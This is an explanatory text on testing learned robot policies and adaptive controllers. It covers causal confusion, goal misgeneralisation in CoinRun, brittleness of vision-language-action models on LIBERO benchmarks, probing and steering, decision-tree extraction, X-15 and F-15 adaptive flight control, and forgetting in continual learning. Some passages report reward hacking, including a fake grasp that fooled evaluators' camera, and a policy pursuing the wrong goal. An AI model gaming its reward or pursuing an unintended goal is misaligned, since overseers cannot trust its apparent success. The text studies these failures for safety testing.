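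Human inspection doesn't necessarily reveal what a robot has learned. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) describes the risk that a robot brings someone a cup and then drops it instead of handing it over. The paper proposes that human auditors mark each stretch of a robot's movement as acceptable or not, and that the results accompany the robot on a specification sheet, but it reports no experiments. Auditors who watched through the same camera as OpenAI's evaluators would presumably have accepted the fake grasp too, so auditors need a measurement that the reward doesn't use, such as the object's weight in the gripper.

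*Causal confusion* affects robots that learn by imitation. The policy relies on something that accompanies the teacher's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary car whose camera images include a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a policy can match the driver's recorded actions by braking when the light is on. That policy drives badly on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

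The experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one network in each pair the teacher's previous action as an extra input, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the teacher's actions in new recordings almost perfectly. When the networks had to perform the tasks themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did as well. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the teacher's actions better.

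De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results from a driving simulator. A policy given the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4, though both numbers varied widely).

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the most common form of causal confusion, in which a policy repeats its previous action. At ten steps a second, a five-second handover has 50 steps, and the gripper opens at one of them. An arm that always repeated its last grip command would match the demonstrations at 49 of the 50 steps (98 percent) but would never let go. Developers therefore can't detect causal confusion by checking predictions against recordings, and have to let the arm act.

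The third problem is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a robot remains skilful in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the policy still dodged the enemies but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

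The reward in CoinRun was correct, and the policy earned it by doing what the designers wanted, so this problem is harder to catch than reward hacking, which careful measurement can expose during training. If every worker in training stood at the right end of the bench, the arm might have learned to carry parts there rather than to the worker, and nobody could tell until a worker stood on the left.

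### Do vision-language-action models follow instructions?

Developers often test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm receives written instructions. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) reports that several models succeed in about 97 percent or more of trials.

The test tasks in the LIBERO benchmark are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90 percent fell to zero in some of these conditions. With the objects moved in one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0, two widely used models, never succeeded, and the newer π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of trials. A robot told to pick up the salad dressing reached for its usual place even after the bottle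 had been removed. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

In the same month, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models while changing seven factors one at a time. The table shows the success rates of three of these models, in percent:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
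| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions. To test whether it understood them, Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, and its success rate hardly changed in the tasks that involve picking out an object. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models they tested tended to fetch the original object.

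Newer models do better on these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model scores 98.2 percent on the original tasks and 87.8 percent on LIBERO-Plus, where π0.5 scores 2.1 points lower. The model in *RoboSeed* (2026) drops from 96.75 to 80.03 percent without any extra training. These drops of about 10 and 17 points are much smaller than most of those in the table.

But an average like this can hide the failures that matter most here. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that leave the familiar movement correct, such as a new wording, from changes that require a different movement. The paper also reports a fault in the LIBERO-PRO software. When the task changed, the software still gave the policy the old instruction but scored it on the new task, so a policy that obeyed its instruction failed. The fault, which the maintainers have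 acknowledged, makes the original scores for changed tasks unusable. The tests with moved objects are unaffected because their instructions stayed the same.

Averaged over four groups of tasks, the corrected success rates for π0.5 and for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 are:

| What changed | Is the familiar movement still right? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 96% | 93% |
| Wording | Yes | 96% | 92% |
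| Look of the objects | Usually | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap places | No | 27% | 1% |
| A different task | No | 26% | 20% |

To find out what the robot did instead, one of the researchers watched 381 simulated trials with π0.5 and compared each with the demonstrations. In 52 percent of the trials the robot performed the original task, and in 15 percent it performed another task it had been trained on. Only 4 percent ended in aimless movement. A second person labelled 117 of the trials and agreed in 91 percent of them on whether the robot was following a familiar pattern.

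The camera guided the robot's movements even when the robot chose the wrong object, so "memorised movements" is not quite the right description. In nine trials, the researchers put the wrong object in the usual place and then shifted it by 10 cm. All nine times, the robot followed the object to its new position and picked it up. If someone swapped the trays of long and short brackets in the factory, the arm might respond to a request for a short bracket by accurately picking up a long one and handing it over.

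These models do respond to instructions in some tasks, but not always correctly. When the scene makes the task clear, a model can manage without the words, and *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) confirms that several models keep high scores on LIBERO with the instruction removed. When the words do matter, a model can respond to them in the wrong way. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), GR00T-N1.6 followed every spatial instruction but only 5 percent of those that identified an object by its colour, where guessing would have given 50 percent. The model had learned to make a particular movement, such as moving down, when the instruction contained "red", wherever the red object was.

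### Changing one thing at a time

All these studies change the situation and watch the behaviour, which developers can also do with the arm. They load one checkpoint, keep the part, the lighting and the starting pose the same, and have a padded mechanical hand arrive 0, 1, 2 or 3 seconds late. Then they fit a line to the release times:

release time = a + b × delay.

If the arm uses the hand as its cue for release, b is close to 1, because each second of delay postpones the release by a second. If it uses elapsed time, b is close to 0. A value of 0.5 could mean that the arm uses both cues or switches between them, so the developers should look at the individual runs as well as the line.

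The result shows that something about the late hand affects the release in the situations tested, but it doesn't identify the exact cue. The hand's shadow also arrives late, and so does the rest of the worker's body in an ordinary handover. The developers could separate these cues by changing the lighting or by having somebody lean in early and reach late.

Removing an input can help explain a good score. To find out why changes in lighting barely affected some models, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every camera, but three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of trials when they blacked out only the camera overlooking the scene. These models had a second camera on the wrist, whose close-up view changes little with the lighting. The result means that the same models might fail if oil got on the wrist camera.

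Testing factors separately can make a robot look more robust than it is. Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and the success rate was consistently lower than it would have been if the effects were independent. An arm that works when a worker is late, and when a worker wears reflective gloves, may still fail when both happen together. With 20 factors there are 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three, so developers have to choose which combinations to test.

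A robot can also fail because the test is flawed, as with the wrong instructions in LIBERO-PRO. Chen and colleagues checked for this with a simple program that was given the exact position of every object. It completed 90 of 100 trials in a group where π0.5 succeeded in 11 percent, so the tasks were possible.

*How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* suggests checking the benchmark by comparing the model's score with that of a lookup program. For each new situation, the program finds the most similar moments in the demonstrations and combines the movements recorded there. If it scores about as well as the complete model, the benchmark can't show that the model learned anything more general.

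### Turning the policy into a decision tree

Developers can also train a simpler model to imitate the network and read that instead. The best-known method of this kind is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action:

1. The developers run the policy and record what it sensed and did.
2. A program fits a tree to these records, giving more weight to moments when a wrong action would be costly.
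3. The tree controls the robot for a while, usually in a simulator, and gets into situations the policy would have avoided.
4. The program looks up what the policy would have done in those situations, adds the answers to the records and fits a new tree.

For the arm, the tree might contain the rule "if the arm has been still for less than 2 seconds, hold; otherwise, release". Anyone can see that this rule doesn't involve the hand. Developers can also check every path through a small tree, which they can't do with the network.

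Whatever they prove this way is true of the tree, but it applies to the network only as far as the two agree. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the proof applies to the network. A tree that never opened the gripper would match the policy's grip command almost all the time, for the same reason that the copycat arm matched its teacher.

The tree can also show the wrong cue. If the hand always took two seconds to arrive in the recorded handovers, questions about the hand and about the clock separate "hold" from "release" equally well, and the program may pick either one regardless of which the network uses. So the records have to include handovers in which the worker was late, ideally from the experiment with delays.

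Trees also need inputs that people can understand. A modest 224-by-224 camera image has 50,176 pixels, and a question about the brightness of one pixel explains nothing. Developers have to supply quantities such as "distance to the hand" and "time since stopping". If they leave out the time, no tree can show that the robot relies on it. A tree with ten levels of questions can also have 1,024 endings, which makes it hardly easier to read than the network. Extraction therefore suits small policies with a few well-chosen inputs much better than vision-language-action models.

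### Looking inside the network

With larger models, researchers examine the numbers that the network computes on the way from image to movement. In *probing*, they try to predict something, such as how far away the hand is, from these numbers. If a simple formula can do this reliably for new handovers, the network contains that information.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out that being able to decode information from a model doesn't establish that the information guides the model's actions. The arm's network might represent the hand's position accurately but still trigger the release based on elapsed time. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change its internal numbers, which they call *steering* or *intervening*, and see whether the robot acts differently.

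Chen and colleagues took 45 trials in which a robot running π0.5 had performed a familiar task instead of the one it was told to do. They compared the model's internal state in each trial with the states that ten different instructions produce in the same scene. In 34 of the 45, the closest match was the task the robot performed. A comparison based only on the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22. So the internal state contained information about the robot's choice beyond which words the instructions had in common.

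While the robot worked on one task, they then kept replacing part of its internal state with the state from the start of another task. In 109 of 200 trials, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object, which never happened without the replacement. With GR00T-N1.7, the arm did so in 121 of 200 trials. That part of the internal state clearly influences where the arm goes.

However, neither model ever completed the other task. The replacement also left the robot without an up-to-date view of the scene, so its behaviour partly reflects a situation that never occurs in normal use. An intervention like this can show that a part of the network matters, but it doesn't fully explain the rule or show that nothing else matters.

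Other groups look for smaller parts of a model that they can name and adjust. In 2025, Häon and colleagues published a method for steering vision-language-action (VLA) models through their internal features, and a 2026 paper, *Sparse autoencoders reveal interpretable and steerable features in VLA models*, breaks a model's internal numbers down into features. If developers found a feature for elapsed time in the arm's network, they could hold it at one second and see whether the arm ever let go. But people choose a label such as "elapsed time" from the examples they have looked at, and the feature might equally track how far the worker has leaned forward, which normally changes at the same pace.

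### Retraining with one cue removed

The methods above examine an existing policy. With controlled learning, developers can also remove one cue, retrain the robot with several random seeds and see whether its behaviour changes.

De Haan and colleagues did this when they trained networks with and without the teacher's previous action. *LangForce* (2026) applies the idea to a vision-language-action model. The model succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials on 24 tasks when trained without instructions and 47.8 percent when trained with them, so the tasks evidently require little language.

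Because retraining produces a different policy, this result shows only that a model can manage without instructions. The model trained with instructions may still rely on them. To find out whether it does, developers have to test the original policy without the instruction.

For the arm, developers could hide the worker from the camera, switch off the force sensor, and retrain. If the retrained arm still completes 97 percent of handovers, it must be using the clock, so the usual tests can't distinguish an arm that uses the clock from one that uses the worker's hand. The arm they intend to ship may well use the hand, but its score on those tests isn't evidence that it does.

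Removing the clock is harder, because the arm has no clock input to switch off. A network with a short memory can work out the time from its own movements. The developers can make the clock useless by retraining the arm with the mechanical hand arriving at a random time between half a second and six seconds after the arm stops. If b rises from 0.1 to 0.95 with each of five seeds, the regular timing in the original training was the cause.

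The CoinRun researchers similarly varied the coin's position. The more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the policy ran past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last 20 percent of the level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere in the level. Developers may therefore not need to cover every possible delay, although a result from one simple game is weak evidence for this.

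Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm, a UR5e, keeping the number of demonstrations at 400 while changing how they spread them across layouts. When all 400 showed one layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. With four layouts that required different movements for the same instruction, it succeeded in 30. That rose to 35 when the learning procedure always processed matching demonstrations from different layouts together. Success in familiar positions dropped slightly, from 40 out of 40 to 37. In simulation, using more of the original demonstrations didn't solve the problem, which suggests that the robot needed more varied demonstrations rather than more of the same kind.

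Taking away a false cue only helps if the robot can perceive the true one. In one early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored simulated scenes from front to back. This changed the correct movement, but the camera images stayed so similar that they gave the policy little information about which movement was correct, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. The same could happen to the arm if arrival times were random and a large casting hid the worker's hand from the camera, because the arm could then use neither the clock nor the sight of the hand.

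More varied training data also doesn't fix every weakness. Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with a changed camera view, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with a changed starting pose.

### What this costs for a large model

A small policy that learns a handover in 2.5 hours, as in the HIL-SERL experiments, is quick to retrain. Training it on five seeds with the cue and five without takes 25 hours of robot time.

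The number of subsets grows quickly with the number of cues, and ten possible cues already give 1,024. Instead of training a separate policy for each subset, De Haan and colleagues train a single network, hiding a random subset of the cues each time and including in the network's input which ones are hidden. Afterwards they run it with different subsets and look for the cues that lead to the best results, or ask the expert about situations in which different subsets lead to different actions. But this requires a list of separate cues, which a camera image doesn't provide, and *Fighting Copycat Agents* notes that the method's results come from simplified settings to which the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need less help from the expert. They start the system in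 different states to find out which cues they can safely hide, but they tested this only on two simple control tasks.

Few manufacturers could afford to repeat a vision-language-action model's original training, which uses a huge collection of recordings, for every cue they suspect. But they can repeat the fine-tuning, the further training on their own task. Fine-tuning one version for each of six suspected cues, plus the unchanged version, with three seeds each, takes 21 training runs. If each policy then does 100 handovers of 30 seconds, the arm is busy for 17.5 hours.

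Researchers also limit how much training they do. For their main comparison, Chen and colleagues left the language part of π0.5 unchanged, trained only the rest, and used three random seeds. For some other comparisons, they trained each version only once. In one of these, the share of trials in which the robot completed five tasks in a row increased from 58 to 76 percent, but part of that increase could be due to the choice of seed.

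Fine-tuning experiments also can't reveal everything the model picked up earlier. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces false cues to the large collections, which combine many smaller sets of recordings. Each set has little variety, and the sets differ greatly from one another. If one laboratory recorded all its handovers at a white table, a model might associate white tables with handovers before the pump manufacturer trains it. The model could still react to white surfaces even if the manufacturer removed them all from its own demonstrations.

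It makes sense to start with the easiest experiment, which is to delay the mechanical hand and see when the arm lets go. Probes and interventions can help explain a suspicious result if developers have access to the model's internal numbers. Retraining is worth the effort for the few cues that could hurt someone. If the answer is still unclear, developers can add a fixed rule that keeps the gripper closed until the wrist sensor registers a pull away from the arm. An arm that times its release by the clock would then no longer drop castings when the worker is late, though its early release commands would still appear in the log of blocked commands.

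## How is a robot's adaptation to changed conditions tested?

An arm that watches the worker's hand, as its developers intended, can still fail when the factory changes. Suppose it has always handed over 0.5 kg brackets and now gets 2 kg castings. It holds them too low and drops some, but an hour later it does well again. The developers need to know how the arm recovered, what it did during that hour, and whether it can still hand over a bracket.

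### Adjusting with and without learning

A robot can adapt even when its policy is frozen. If the policy network has a short memory, the robot can push harder after its recent movements fall short, while the network's parameters stay the same. A separate program might estimate the weight in the gripper and pass it to the policy. Alternatively, the learning procedure may be running and changing the policy itself.

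Restarting the arm helps to show whether it adapted through its memory or through a change in its policy. The developers clear its memory after it has adapted and give it another casting. If the adjustment was in the memory, the arm sags again and recovers within seconds. If the policy has changed, the arm copes immediately. Comparing the policy's parameters before and after adaptation is a more direct test.

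With a frozen policy, testers can clear the memory before every trial, so the trials don't influence one another and a success rate is meaningful. They should also change the conditions in the middle of a movement, because the memory still reflects the old conditions at that point.

When a robot's policy changes during a test, each whole run of learning counts as one observation of how the robot adapts. If an arm that learned to hand over brackets is switched to castings, forty handovers of castings in one run are a single observation. To get another, developers reload the original checkpoint and the learning procedure's working data, then start again with a different seed or order of parts. They also have to retest the arm on brackets, because it uses the same parameters for both parts and learning castings changes them.

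### Change one thing, then change it back

A test of adaptation could have four steps:

1. Switch learning off and measure how well the arm hands over brackets.
2. Change one thing, such as the payload, and measure again before any learning.
3. Switch learning on, let the arm practise, and save a checkpoint every ten trials.
4. Switch learning off, bring back the brackets, and repeat the measurement from step 1.

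The change could also be oil on the parts, a joint locked by software to imitate a failed motor, or a padded mechanical hand that moves like a different worker. A real worker would also adapt to the arm, which would make the result harder to interpret.

To follow the arm's progress, developers can run each saved checkpoint 100 times with learning off. In this invented case, the arm recovers once it is within three percentage points of its original success rate:

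| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss | Success before the change minus success right after it | 96% − 60% = 36 points |
| Time to recover | Practice trials until success is within 3 points of the original rate | 40 trials |
| Worst deviation | Highest force on the mechanical hand during practice | 165 newtons, with a limit of 140 |
| Final performance | Success with castings after recovery | 94% |
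| Loss of the old skill | Original success with brackets minus success when they return | 96% − 85% = 11 points |

The arm exceeded the force limit while adapting, and it now fails with 15 percent of brackets instead of 4 percent. A tester who looked only at final performance would miss both problems and conclude that the arm had adapted almost perfectly. The tester would also miss the failures during practice. If success rose steadily from 60 to 94 percent, about nine of the 40 practice handovers failed, compared with the one or two expected at the arm's earlier failure rate with brackets.

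When each rate comes from 100 trials, the 11-point loss has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the arm has probably lost some skill. The 2-point difference between 96 and 94 percent could easily be due to chance.

The loss of an old skill through new learning is called *catastrophic forgetting*. To check whether the castings caused it, developers can reload the original checkpoint and let the arm practise 40 more times with brackets. If success drops to 85 percent again, continued learning causes the drop, whatever the payload. Developers can also switch learning back on after step 4 and count how many trials the arm needs to relearn the brackets.

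Monitoring for unusual behaviour can't replace these measurements, because a deviation in an adapting robot may be a fault or an improvement. *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots* (Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur, 2022) makes this point, though it is mainly about malicious software. It proposes simulating an adaptation before the robots carry it out, with a fail-safe mode if no acceptable adaptation exists, but doesn't test the proposal.

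### The X-15's adaptive controller

Since the 1950s, aircraft engineers have tested controllers that adjust themselves in flight. One of the hardest tests was on the X-15, an American rocket plane that climbed until its control surfaces had almost no air to act on and then returned to dense air. The same tail movement could therefore have very different effects within one flight.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller in one of the three X-15 aircraft adapted to changing conditions. The controller compared the rotation the pilot had asked for with the rotation the aircraft achieved, and moved the control surfaces to reduce the difference. It increased the strength of this reaction, called the *gain*, until the system began to oscillate at the edge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.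 The aircraft responded almost uniformly in very different conditions, and engineers didn't need to know its aerodynamics accurately in advance.

The flights also showed that the pilot's commands could lower the gain at a bad moment. At other times the gain was too high, and mechanical imperfections and saturated electronics caused the aircraft's motions to grow instead of dying out.

Pilots generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed, partly because the controller compensated. NASA counts this as reliability, but compensation can also hide a problem. If one of the arm's motors weakens and the learning procedure compensates, the success rate may stay at 96 percent until the motor has no reserve strength left. Developers should therefore record both how well the robot performs and how much it has had to adjust.

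The pilot Michael Adams died on 15 November 1967, on the 65th flight of that aircraft. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment began to disturb the electrical system, and the disturbance lasted almost three minutes. The aircraft later went into a spin and came out of it upside down in a dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later.

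The original accident board recommended adding a heading indicator to the control room and screening pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Both measures address the pilot's loss of orientation. Decades later, NASA reopened the case to settle remaining questions about the aircraft's systems, including the adaptive controller. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident that killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

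Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance set off the accident and that the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Engineers had known that the controller tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by disengaging the controller when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. The flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

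The controller was therefore one cause among several. According to the re-analysis, management was also to blame. It hadn't required tests of the experiment's equipment under flight conditions, because that equipment didn't count as critical to flight. Testing the controller alone wouldn't have covered an electrical fault from elsewhere in the aircraft. NASA didn't abandon adaptive control, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that an adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

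### Learning to fly with a stuck tail surface

In the 2000s, NASA tested a controller whose neural networks changed during flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe the tests, flown in a modified F-15 fighter, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft would respond like an ideal model. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections when the aircraft's response differed from the model's.

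Each network multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. It updated the weights 80 times a second according to the rule

change in W = −G (U·B + L·|U|·W) Δt.

W is a weight, U is the error and B is the input to that weight. G sets the learning speed, Δt is the time step, and the term with L pulls weights back toward zero so that they don't grow too large.

The engineers restricted the learning by capping the networks' weights and making the networks ignore errors inside a *dead zone*, which was 20 percent wider than the errors seen during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator. The networks ran on a separate research computer, while the flight-critical computer applied its own limits and safety monitors.

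To simulate a failure, the engineers commanded the left stabilator to stay in a fixed position. A stabilator is a movable tail surface that controls both pitch and roll. With the left one stuck, a pitch command produced only half the intended pitching force and made the aircraft roll. Two pilots tried to hold a position in formation with another aircraft, first without the failure, then with it, and finally with the failure and learning switched on.

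The table gives the two pilots' ratings for precise tracking on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Without the failure, both gave the aircraft a 2.

| Stabilator's fixed position | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
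| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

Learning brought no consistent improvement. In one of pilot A's flights, the aircraft responded faster in pitch, and unwanted rolling caused by pitch commands fell by about 30 percent. But pilot B twice had a *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll, in which the pilot's corrections keep the motion going instead of stopping it.

To find the cause, the engineers recorded the weights at the end of each flight, held them constant in a mathematical model of the aircraft, as developers can do with a checkpoint of the arm, and then changed individual weights. In one case, the main cause was a weight in the pitch network that reacted to rolling. Setting it to zero restored a normal roll response but brought back some of the unwanted pitching. Strengthening a weight in the roll network, from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50, restored the roll response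 with no apparent drawback.

The network hadn't made that second change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. The dead zone was meant to stop the network from learning too much from small errors, but here it also prevented useful learning. The engineers concluded that it should be smaller, but not so small that the network would react to every minor error. Another weight repeatedly reached its limit, which may have held back the improvement in pitch.

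A pilot's own learning can also complicate the comparison. Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between two flights without help from the network, apparently because the pilot had learned to handle the failure. If the developers had turned learning off for the first flight and on for the second, they might have credited the network with the pilot's progress. Testing the two conditions in a random order would make this mistake less likely.

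In a summary of the programme, Bosworth reports that turbulence and measurement noise didn't disrupt the learning, and that the safety system disengaged it only after very aggressive pilot inputs. These results are useful for judging the protective measures, but they don't show that the adaptation made the aircraft easier to fly. NASA later flew an improved version of the controller with considerably better results.

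### What a proof of stability assumes

Engineers can test only some of the possible changes, so they also look for a mathematical argument that the adaptation can't make errors grow without limit. For a simplified arm, let e be the error in the speed of its hand, θ the unknown effect of a casting's weight, and θ̂ the controller's estimate of θ. Suppose the error changes at the rate

ė = −k e + (θ − θ̂) φ.

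The number k is positive and describes how quickly the ordinary controller reduces an error. φ is a known signal that describes how the effect of the weight depends on the arm's pose. The controller changes its estimate at the rate γ e φ, where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Engineers then combine both errors in one number:

V = e²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ).

If θ is constant, the rate at which V changes is

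e·(−k e + (θ − θ̂) φ) − (θ − θ̂) e φ = −k e².

The terms containing θ − θ̂ cancel, and the result is never positive, so V can't increase. This means neither the speed error nor the estimation error can grow without limit. If φ also stays within limits, the speed error shrinks to zero. The estimate may still be wrong, for example if the arm stays in a pose where the weight has no effect.

The proof assumes that the weight stays constant, that its effect has the form θφ, and that the motors carry out every command fully and without delay. A real arm can violate these assumptions. If a casting is too heavy for the motors, for example, the hand sags even at full power, and the controller keeps raising its estimate because the error doesn't go away. When the worker takes the casting, the arm jerks upward.

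There must also be no other disturbance. If friction or noise adds an unknown term d, V changes at the rate −k e² + e d, which can be positive when the error is smaller than |d|/k. The estimate can then drift even though nothing about the casting has changed. A dead zone prevents this by stopping adaptation when the error is small. If k is 5 per second and d is at most 0.1 m/s², the dead zone has to cover speed errors of up to 0.02 m/s. The F-15 flights showed that a dead zone can also block adaptation to real problems, since these can produce small errors too.

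Developers can test each of the proof's assumptions. They can alternate quickly between brackets and castings, delay the commands by a few hundredths of a second, or give the arm a part that takes its motors close to their limit. If the arm handles these cases, the proof is more relevant to the real machine.

A stable system is not robust if a small departure from the situation that engineers analysed can make it unstable. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributed the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". This puts more blame on the controller than the later re-analysis does. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances of the accident in a detailed simulation and designed a "provably correct" replacement that recovers in it. The simulation is good evidence that the replacement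 handles this known failure, but the proof covers other failures only if they also satisfy its assumptions.

### Adaptation in legged robots and drones

In *RMA* (2021), Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik used a frozen policy with memory to control a four-legged robot. In simulation, the policy received a short description of conditions such as friction, payload and motor strength. A real robot can't measure these directly, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate the description from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. Neither network changed its parameters on the real robot.

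In the reported trials, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, and it managed a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70 percent of attempts. Its simulated training had included no sinking ground, vegetation or stairs. This approach makes testing easier because the policy has no old skill to overwrite. But the robot can adapt only in ways its two networks learned beforehand.

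A robot can also search for a new way of moving after damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret (2015) used a simulator to build a large collection of different movements. When a six-legged robot was damaged, it tried a few promising movements from the collection, using the results to choose the next, and found a working gait in less than two minutes. The researchers tested this robot with five kinds of damage, and a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint failure. For an arm beside a worker, the movements it tries during the search matter as much as the one it chooses, so the developers would have to run the search in the fenced cell.

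O'Connell, Shi and colleagues combined learning with the kind of stability argument described above in *Neural-Fly* (2022). They trained a network on 12 minutes of drone flights in different winds and then froze it. In flight, the controller changed only a small set of coefficients that weighted the network's outputs. Because the predicted force depends linearly on these coefficients, the researchers could prove limits on the drone's error. In winds of up to 12.1 m/s, the drone followed its path more accurately than it did with the other controllers they tested.

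The proof doesn't apply to a robot that changes all the parameters of a large network, so developers of such robots have to rely much more on experiments.

### Forgetting in vision-language-action models

*Continual learning* means training a model on new tasks one after another. For vision-language-action models, *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) describes the goal as gaining new skills in changing surroundings while keeping the old ones. Learning a new task is different from adapting to a heavier casting, but the arm's developers also have to preserve old skills if teaching it to sort parts makes it worse at handing them over.

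Whether a model forgets old tasks depends greatly on whether it keeps practising them. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on real robot arms. The ten tasks, five using one arm and five using two, included stacking bowls, folding clothes and packing a bag. Each task had 300 or 500 demonstrations. The robot received partial credit for completing steps of a task, up to a maximum score of 100.

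They measured forgetting by *backward transfer*:

BWT = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [c(i, K) − c(i, i)], summed over tasks i = 1 to K − 1.

K is the number of tasks, and c(i, j) is the score on task i after training on task j. A negative result means the model got worse at earlier tasks. If the invented arm learned castings after brackets, its backward transfer would be 85 − 96 = −11.

The researchers compared ordinary training on one task after another with *experience replay*, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. They also trained a model on all five tasks at once with the same number of training steps as replay:

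| Training method | One arm: final score | One arm: BWT | Two arms: final score | Two arms: BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All tasks at once | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

Without replay, the model's score for hanging a cup ended at zero. In the one-arm experiment, replay with a store of roughly 100 old demonstrations prevented this, and even about ten were enough to keep average backward transfer slightly above zero. Backward transfer also rose with the share of training batches that came from old tasks, from −21.1 at 5 percent to +1.5 at 20 percent and +8.7 at 50 percent. At 50 percent, however, the model learned new tasks less well. All experiments used the same random seed, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

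*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports simulated experiments on LIBERO in which the pretrained models π0 and GR00T N1.5 forgot almost nothing when 20 percent of the old data was replayed. Averaged over four groups of tasks, π0 improved by 1.6 percentage points on old tasks and GR00T lost 2.7. Three smaller models without prior training lost between 12.7 and 24.5 points.

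But without replay, the two large models lost between 56 and 76 points in the groups tested. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks underestimate forgetting, because their tasks are too similar and may overlap with the models' earlier training data. They may be right, but the losses without replay are roughly comparable in the two papers, though the papers calculate forgetting somewhat differently. Both papers support the conclusion that a large model can retain old skills if it keeps training on them.

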